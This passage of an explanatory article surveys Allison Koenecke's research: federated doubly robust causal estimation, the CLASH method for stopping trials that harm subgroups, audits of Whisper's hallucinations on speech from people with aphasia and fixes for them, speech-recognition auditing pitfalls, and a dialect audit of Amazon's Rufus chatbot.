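If doctors gave a drug to every man over 80, overlap would fail, because there would be no untreated men of that age for comparison. Researchers can look for this problem in the data, but they can't check unconfoundedness that way. The critic of the alpha-blocker study doubts that unconfoundedness holds.

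The combined effect is the average of the sites' effects, weighted by each site's share of the patients, p_k:

τ = Σ p_k τ_k

Suppose a drug lowers the death rate by 4 percentage points at a hospital with 3,000 patients and by 8 points at one with 1,000. Weighting each hospital by its share of the patients gives a combined effect of 0.75 × (−4) + 0.25 × (−8) = −5 points.

Inverse-propensity weighting, introduced earlier, is one way to estimate each τ_k, but it goes wrong if the propensity scores are wrong. A safer method also uses a model of the outcome. Let m₁(X) and m₀(X) be its predictions for a patient with and without treatment. The estimated effect is then the average, over all patients, of

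m₁(X) − m₀(X) + W(Y − m₁(X))/e(X) − (1 − W)(Y − m₀(X))/(1 − e(X))

The last two terms use the weighted prediction errors to correct the model. The method is "doubly robust", meaning it works in large samples if either the outcome model or the propensity model is right.

The 200 imaginary patients from the introduction to propensity scores show how. Half were severely ill, and the drug's true benefit was ten percentage points. Suppose the outcome model ignores severity and predicts a 58% chance of recovery for everyone with the drug and 72% for everyone without it, which makes the drug look harmful. With the correct propensity scores, the weighted errors come to +12 points with the drug and −12 points without it. Adding them to the predictions gives 70% and 60%, the correct ten-point benefit. If the outcome model is correct but every propensity score is wrongly set to 0.5, the prediction errors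 cancel out within each severity group, and the estimate is still ten points. If both models are wrong, the method no longer provides this protection.

In the most flexible version of the method, each site needs to send only its estimated effect, the variance of that estimate and its number of patients, and the sites can use different models. Sites that are similar enough to share a model can get a more precise estimate by also sending the model's coefficients, with matrices that describe how precisely the data determine each coefficient and how the coefficients depend on one another. Neither version requires the many rounds of exchange that some other federated methods do.

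### How pooling can leave the range

The usual way to combine estimates is inverse-variance weighting, which gives more precise estimates more influence. For two estimates b₁ and b₂ with variances v₁ and v₂, the result is

b = (b₁/v₁ + b₂/v₂) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

Both weights are positive, so the result always lies between b₁ and b₂. The 2021 alpha-blocker study used this simple form. But a model usually has several coefficients, and pooling them together turns the variances into matrices, so the result for each coefficient may not lie between the two original estimates. Xiong and colleagues illustrate this with figures from the men with acute respiratory distress, using a model reduced to two coefficients, one for the drug and one for age. A negative drug coefficient means lower odds of ventilation and death.

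| Estimate | Drug coefficient | Age coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MarketScan alone | −0.67 | 2.03 |
| Optum alone | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Pooled, one age coefficient for both | −0.71 | 1.42 |
| Pooled, separate age coefficients | −0.33 | 2.05 and −0.13 |

In the third row, the drug looks better in the two databases combined than in either one alone. This happens because the age coefficient differs between the databases, and pooling replaces the two values with a single one, 1.42. Each database's drug coefficient then shifts to compensate. In MarketScan, lowering the age coefficient lowers the drug coefficient from −0.67 to −1.01. In Optum, the two coefficients are linked in the opposite direction, so raising the age coefficient also lowers the drug coefficient, from −0.02 to −0.44. The weighted average of −1.01 and −0.44 is −0.71.

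The fourth row uses the same matrices but lets each database keep its own age coefficient, which puts the drug coefficient back between the two originals. Xiong and colleagues' method allows this for any coefficient that seems to differ between sites. It also replaces the variance matrices with weights based on the curvature of each site's likelihood function, which measures how quickly the model's fit worsens as the coefficients move away from their best values. They chose these weights so that the combined coefficients come close to those that would best fit the merged records.

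To test the method against a known answer, the researchers drew two samples of 6,000 from the MarketScan patients with acute respiratory distress, making one resemble MarketScan and the other Optum in age and year. They then compared the federated results with an analysis of the two samples merged. Over 50 repetitions, the merged analysis gave an average drug coefficient of −0.65. Inverse-variance weighting was off by 1.26 on average, nearly twice the size of the effect, and the new method with separate age coefficients was off by 0.05.

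When they applied the method to the real databases, the combined estimates fell between the separate ones and still favoured alpha blockers. One weakness in the medical evidence is that nearly all the apparent benefit in acute respiratory distress came from MarketScan, whose patients were all 65 or younger. The coefficient there was −0.67, an odds ratio of about 0.51, compared with −0.02, or about 0.98, in the other database.

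Combining data doesn't always reduce uncertainty. For pneumonia, the combined confidence interval was wider than the one from Optum alone, because weighting by number of patients gives the much noisier MarketScan estimate substantial influence. The wider interval is a consequence of estimating an average for everyone in both databases. The theory also assumes a small number of sites with many patients each, and Xiong and colleagues leave the case of many small sites to future work.

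### When a trial harms a minority

A randomised trial avoids the problem of hidden differences, but it can expose people to a harmful treatment. Researchers therefore check the data at set points during the trial and may stop it early. They usually look at the average over all participants, which can hide serious harm to a few. *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (Adam, Yin and colleagues, 2023), presented at the large machine-learning conference NeurIPS, describes a way to detect such harm. Hammaad Adam of MIT was the lead author, and his co-authors included Lester Mackey of Microsoft Research and Koenecke.

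In a trial designed for 2,000 people, a treatment might have no effect on 90% of participants but raise a harmful outcome by one standard deviation in the other 10%, who might be the elderly. The average harm across all participants would be only a tenth of a standard deviation. At the halfway point, with 500 people in each arm, a standard test would typically give a score of about 1.6, below the stopping threshold of 2.37. In Adam and colleagues' simulations, such a trial stopped less than 20% of the time. If the researchers knew which group to test, the 100 or so vulnerable people enrolled by then would be enough to give a score of about 5. If a treatment harms half the participants and helps the other half equally, the average effect is zero, and the usual test is designed to let the trial continue at least 95% of the time.

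Nobody normally knows in advance who is vulnerable. Adam and colleagues' method, which they call CLASH, estimates it from characteristics such as age. At each check, a machine-learning model estimates the treatment's effect on people like participant i, along with a standard error. CLASH turns these into a weight, roughly the probability that the treatment harms that person:

weight = 1 − Φ((δ − estimated effect) / standard error)

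Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and δ is the smallest effect the researchers care about. With δ at 0.1 and a standard error of 0.2, a person with an estimated harm of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.98, and a person with an estimated benefit of 0.3 gets 0.02. The researchers then apply these weights to the participants in whatever stopping test they prefer. The model never uses a person's own outcome to estimate the effect on that person. Otherwise, people who did badly by chance would get high weights and cause false alarms.

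In simulated trials with 4,000 participants, an eighth of whom were vulnerable, CLASH stopped harmful trials significantly more often than the usual approach and SUBTLE, an earlier method for mixed populations. When the harm was large, it did as well as a test run with prior knowledge of who was vulnerable. It stopped harmless trials no more often than the other methods. In simulations of a clinical trial that measured time to recovery, with a quarter of the patients harmed, CLASH raised the chance of stopping by 20 percentage points.

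The one test on real data used a technology company's experiment with a software update, in which about half of 500,000 people received the update. It made the software noticeably worse for users in one of eight regions, slightly worse in three others and better in two. With checks after every 20,000 people, CLASH would have stopped the experiment at 40,000, the usual approach at 60,000 and SUBTLE at 80,000. An ideal test, which looked only at the worst-affected region, would also have stopped at 40,000. The stopping point can depend on the order in which people arrive. When the researchers shuffled the data 1,000 times, CLASH stopped at the same point as the ideal test in 63% of the shuffles.

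CLASH's value in medicine is less certain because the evidence there comes only from simulations. It may do no better than existing methods in trials with fewer than 100 people, a typical size for the first tests of a drug in humans, and it performs poorly with hundreds of recorded characteristics. Researchers must also decide for themselves what to do about the harm. They might end the trial, continue it without the vulnerable group, or continue it unchanged if the harm is minor compared with the benefit, such as a headache from a drug that cures cancer.

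Koenecke may have begun this work during her postdoc at Microsoft Research. Five of her six co-authors worked at Microsoft, and the software data date from 2022, the year she moved to Cornell. However, the paper lists her under Cornell, acknowledges funding from a partnership between LinkedIn and Cornell's computing college, and gives no start date for the project.

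## Audits at Cornell: invented text, aphasia and dialect

Koenecke's best-known study at Cornell, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), looked for hallucinations in the transcripts of Whisper, the speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. In speech recognition, a hallucination is a phrase or sentence that the software adds with no basis in the recording. Her co-authors were Anna Seo Gyeong Choi of Cornell, Katelyn Mei of the University of Washington, Hilke Schellmann of New York University's journalism department and Mona Sloane of the University of Virginia.

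### Finding the invented text

The recordings came from AphasiaBank, a collection of interviews with people who have aphasia and a control group. Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that can make speech halting. The interviewees retold fairy tales, described pictures and talked about their lives. The team cut interviews with 437 people in the United States into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each, 5,335 from speakers with aphasia and 7,805 from the control group.

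In April and May 2023, the researchers ran every segment through Whisper twice, on its default settings with the language set to English. Invented text tended to change between runs, while text based on real speech stayed much the same. For example, after one person said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added text about a mixing bowl of softened butter in the first transcript and about sticks dipped in egg wash in the second. The researchers therefore used a program to find segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript, then checked those segments by hand.

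They confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4% of the total. Since 125 of these had hallucinations in both runs, 312 of the 26,280 transcripts were affected, or 1.2%. The true number is probably higher, because the method misses any hallucination that was identical in both runs. The count also leaves out text in other languages, which Whisper sometimes produced despite the English setting.

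Hallucinations appeared in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. When the researchers matched the groups on age, gender, race, education and other characteristics, the rates were 1.8% and 1.1%.

Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the 312 transcripts harmful. The largest category, at 19%, was the perpetuation of violence, which also covers sexual innuendo and stereotypes. When one person said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, Whisper added that "he killed a number of people". Inaccurate associations, such as made-up names, relationships or illnesses, appeared in 13%, and 8% conveyed false authority, for example by imitating a YouTuber or directing readers to a website. Some transcripts fell into more than one category.

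The 38% figure, about one transcript in 220, reflects the researchers' judgment of the harm such text could do. It includes some fairly mild cases, such as "Thank you for watching!" after a line about Cinderella. The more serious inventions are dangerous partly because they are fluent. The researchers point out that a reader can guess that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins", but a complete invented sentence gives no such clue.

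### Pauses and other causes

People with aphasia often pause. On average, 41% of the length of their segments contained little or no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the control group. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that Whisper was responding to the background noise in these gaps.

Their own evidence for this is modest. Among speakers with aphasia, the non-vocal share was 42.4% in segments with hallucinations and 40.6% in the rest. In the control group, it was 16.2% and 15.4%. They also modeled the odds of a hallucination with a logistic regression that controlled for the speaker's characteristics and the number of words. The coefficient for the non-vocal share was 0.951, so going from all speech to no speech multiplies the odds by e^0.951, or about 2.6. The 26-point difference between the two groups multiplies them by e^(0.951 × 0.26), or about 1.3. The observed odds were about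 1.4 times as high for speakers with aphasia, so pauses could explain much of the gap. But speakers with aphasia also said fewer words per segment, which lowered their risk, so something else may have contributed too.

An experiment by Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), reported in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, provides stronger evidence. They took 80 short recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added sounds before or after the speech. They detected hallucinations in 0.3% of the transcripts with one second of added sound, 11.9% with ten seconds and 44.5% with thirty. The speech had not changed, so the added sound must have caused the errors. Adding pure silence also caused hallucinations.

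The likely reason is that Whisper's decoder, the part that writes the transcript, predicts each word from the audio and the words before it. When the audio contains little evidence of speech, the decoder produces text that was common in its training data, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026). This would explain the frequent thanks to viewers. Some of the invented text in Barański and colleagues' tests credited the volunteer subtitlers of Amara, a captioning site, which suggests that Whisper's training data included video subtitles. Koenecke and colleagues cited a news report that OpenAI had used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos for training GPT-4, but that is evidence about GPT-4's training data, not Whisper's.

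Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable hallucinations when they ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI. This comparison was biased against Whisper, because they had chosen segments on which it had failed. However, when the team tested Whisper and systems from the same five companies on longer stretches of AphasiaBank speech, they again found invented text only in Whisper's output.

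The sample limits how far the rates apply elsewhere. Of the 437 speakers, 390 were white. All 437 answered a standard set of questions, and speech on other topics might produce other kinds of invented text.

### OpenAI's response and later versions

An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press in October 2024 that the company appreciated the researchers' findings, was continually studying how to reduce hallucinations and used such feedback when updating its models. Whisper had already improved by the time the paper came out. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 segments in December 2023, only 12 still produced hallucinations, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. Chance can't explain the drop, because two-thirds of the segments had produced hallucinations in both earlier runs. The researchers thought a late-November update was the likely reason.

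Whisper still invents text, and it is still widely used. Zolkepli reports about 4.6 million monthly downloads of one version, large-v3, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Recent papers report hallucination rates much higher than 1%, but they mostly use audio that contains no speech. Barański and colleagues found that large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of 301,317 such clips. In Zolkepli's tests, the model produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room noise and 97% of 600 music clips.

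Zolkepli's search through existing audio collections helps reconcile these figures with Koenecke's. In a collection of YouTube clips with heavy background noise, 54.7% triggered a hallucination or a long repetition. In a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos that its makers had cut down to the speech, only 0.41% did. The AphasiaBank segments were more like the second collection. The rates also depend on what counts as a hallucination. If a stray full stop counts, large-v3's rate on room noise rises from 61.9% to 100%.

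Removing the parts of a recording without speech before Whisper processes it can reduce hallucinations, as can retraining the model on clips whose correct transcript is blank. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports over 80% fewer hallucinations on non-speech audio from changing the model itself, with no loss of accuracy on speech. But Zolkepli found that training on blank clips can also make a model miss real speech. One version of Whisper that its developers had trained partly on non-speech audio produced the least text on noise, but it recovered only 41% of phrases that someone really said, compared with 70% for large-v3. Zolkepli therefore added synthetic recordings of Whisper's stock phrases, so that the model would learn to transcribe "thank you for watching" when a person says it.

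A third approach leaves the trained model alone and changes its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a clip. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, compared noise clips that led to invented text with noise clips that did not, and found the main directions in which the decoder's activations differed. They then removed those directions:

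h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

Here h is the decoder's state, the rows of B are the directions to remove, and α sets how much to remove. The change raises Whisper's estimate that a clip contains no speech, so its built-in filter discards more of the invented text. To protect real speech, one version makes the change only when Whisper already assigns some probability to the clip containing no speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues made a related change in the encoder, the part of Whisper that processes the sound, in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026).

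| Fix | Test audio | Rate before | Rate after | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing non-speech first (Barański and colleagues) | Speech with added sounds | 21.3% | 0.2% | Needs separate software |
| Retraining (Zolkepli) | Room noise | 61.9% | 2.4% | More errors across 58 languages |
| Changing the decoder's activations (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | Environmental sounds | 31.3% | 3.7% | Rejects 0.4% to 10% of speech clips |
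| Changing the encoder's activations (Aparin and colleagues) | Non-speech clips | 86.9% | 27.3% | Slightly more errors on speech |

The rows are not directly comparable because the researchers used different audio and settings. Zolkepli's 2.4% is a single clip out of 42. The retrained model still produced words for 47.8% of 4,421 real recordings without speech, nearly all of which had set off hallucinations in the original model. These results show that engineers can greatly reduce hallucinations on noise and silence, but they don't establish how often current versions of Whisper invent text when someone with aphasia is speaking.

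### How standard audits mislead

The same five researchers used AphasiaBank again to examine how people audit speech recognition. They posted a first version in 2025 and presented the final one at FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing, in 2026. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) began *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* with a standard comparison of six services, using transcripts from October 2023. All six had a higher word error rate (WER) for the 321 speakers with aphasia than for the 216 in the control group. The best, Rev AI, had rates of 12% and 6%, and the worst, Microsoft, had 17% and 9%.

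The first pitfall is how auditors tidy the text before counting errors. One speaker began "H- h- he he wanted to, they were um" and, after another false start, finished with "they were having a ball". An auditor might keep all of this or reduce it to "He wanted to, they were having a ball." If software leaves out "um", that counts as an error when the reference transcript keeps the word, but not when the auditor strips such fillers from both texts. For speakers with aphasia, Whisper did significantly better than Amazon's service with minimal tidying but significantly worse with extensive tidying.

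When the researchers asked people with aphasia which version of the transcript they wanted, all six who answered chose the tidiest because it was closest to what they had meant to say. Six people are too few to represent everyone with aphasia, and some participants thought less tidy transcripts could help them track their progress in speech therapy. Still, their answers are a reason to ask users before deciding what counts as a correct transcript.

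Auditors can also hide large differences by treating a group as uniform. Averaged over the six services, the WER was 7% for the control group, 13% for people with fluent aphasia, who can produce whole sentences, and 21% for those with non-fluent aphasia, who struggle to get words out. Whisper had the third-lowest error rate of the six for anomic aphasia, a mild form, and the highest for global aphasia, the most severe. The last result is uncertain because only 12 people in the sample had global aphasia, but it shows how someone relying on an overall ranking could choose the wrong product.

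The third pitfall is relying on WER alone. WER doesn't measure meaning, so an invented claim about medication counts the same as any other added words. Mei and colleagues therefore counted hallucinations separately and confirmed 56 in Whisper's output, 53 of them in transcripts of speakers with aphasia. That is 0.9% of all segments, close to the rate in *Careless Whisper*, but the total may be higher because the researchers checked only some of the files by hand.

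The basic finding still holds, since every service did worse with aphasia however the team cleaned up the text. The first version, *Addressing Pitfalls in Auditing Practices of Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (2025), acknowledges that the fuller audit gives similar results on average. The fuller audit is most useful for choosing between products and finding the people they serve worst. *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026), by Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues including Koenecke and Choi, argues more generally that the field's metrics measure the wrong things, and that including people in a data set is different from serving them well.

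### Chatbots and dialect

Koenecke has also tested systems that work with written language. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), Emma Harvey, René Kizilcec and Koenecke, all at Cornell, set out a way to check whether a chatbot gives worse help to people who write in certain dialects. An auditor chooses a chatbot, collects questions people would really ask it, rewrites them in several dialects, submits every version and compares the quality of the answers. Outsiders can do this without access to the company's code.

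Earlier researchers had often tested language models on existing tweets. Harvey and colleagues found a problem with one popular data set, which pairs tweets in African American English with "translations" into standard American English. The paid translators had often made the text more formal, and in over 10% of the pairs, common swear words appeared more often in the original than in the translation. A model that responded badly to the originals might have been reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect. To avoid this, Harvey and colleagues suggest asking dialect speakers to write the questions or, if that costs too much, using a program called Multi-VALUE, which applies grammatical rules from a linguists' database of 235 features of 51 varieties of English.

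They tried the method on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. They took questions Amazon had published as suggestions or examples and produced versions in standard American, African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. They then made each version less formal in steps, first removing capitals, then removing punctuation, and finally adding typing errors. This gave 720 prompts, which they entered by hand in Amazon's app.

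Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to those in standard American English. Much of the difficulty came from the omission of "is" or "are", which also causes errors in speech recognition. Rufus was wrong 6% of the time (6 of 108 prompts) when a question about a specific product included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?" It was wrong 69% of the time (25 of 36) when the question was "This jacket machine washable?", because it searched for other products instead of answering.

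The difference is too large to dismiss, but it is based on 144 prompts that seem to be variations on only six questions. A program wrote the dialect versions, and real customers may write to a chatbot differently. Harvey and colleagues accept that their results are evidence of bias against text with certain features, and that showing bias against the people who speak a dialect would require prompts written by those people. Amazon could still act on the finding by training Rufus to handle questions without the verb.

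The researchers also built an imitation of Rufus from an OpenAI model and instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's own. The imitation matched Rufus more than 90% of the time on whether to express uncertainty or ask for clarification. Auditors can test far more prompts with a copy like this, but this one had no access to Amazon's product pages, so the researchers could not use it to check whether answers were correct.

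At Cornell, Koenecke also worked with Harvey and Kizilcec again, interviewing teachers and software companies about language models in schools. Teachers worried about wider effects on education, while the companies concentrated on faulty output. She and other colleagues found that most of the language models they tested favoured mainland Chinese vocabulary over Taiwanese, yet favoured Taiwanese names when choosing whom to hire. She also worked on the study of gendered language in capital trial transcripts, and on one showing that checks for unequal care can mislead when clinics record patients' race late.

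### Public role

Much of the public attention to Whisper's hallucinations came from an October 2024 Associated Press investigation, which many other outlets republished. Garance Burke wrote it with Schellmann, one of Koenecke's co-authors, so the article and the study are not fully independent. Burke and Schellmann reported that more than 30,000 clinicians in 40 health systems were using a Whisper-based transcription tool from the company Nabla, and that it had transcribed about 7 million medical visits. Nabla deleted the original audio, so doctors could not use it to check a transcript. The company said it knew Whisper could hallucinate and was working on the problem.

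Mei and colleagues cite these figures as a reason for concern about patients with aphasia. But neither the article nor Koenecke's studies measured how often Nabla's transcripts contained invented text. Nabla had adapted Whisper for medical conversations, so one cannot assume that the 1% rate from AphasiaBank holds for the 7 million visits.

Koenecke is also concerned about hiring. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado and other lawyers filed a complaint against the software company Intuit and HireVue, which supplies technology for video interviews. Their client, a Deaf Indigenous woman, worked for Intuit and had applied for a promotion. According to the complaint, Intuit refused her request for human captioning, gave her an automated video interview and turned her down, advising her to practise "active listening". The lawyers also allege that speech recognition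 is likely to work worse for Deaf and non-white applicants. HireVue replied that the complaint had no merit and rested on the mistaken assumption that Intuit had used HireVue's AI-based assessment in the interview. Intuit also denied the allegations.

Koenecke's studies can't settle that dispute. They measured errors in transcribing the speech of Black and white Americans and of people with aphasia, but did not test HireVue's software, the speech of Deaf applicants or anyone's hiring decisions. If HireVue is right, automated scoring played no part in the rejection, though the disagreement over captions would remain.

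Koenecke has spoken to Axios about the use of speech recognition in hiring, health care and criminal justice. *Careless Whisper* describes the dangers in all three. An employer might reject an applicant over violent words that the software invented, a medical note might list drugs that nobody prescribed, and a court might rely on a statement that a defendant never made. Koenecke and colleagues add that employers who use biased transcription may be breaking American disability law. They present these as risks and do not document actual cases. Their first request is that companies warn Whisper's users that transcripts may contain invented text.
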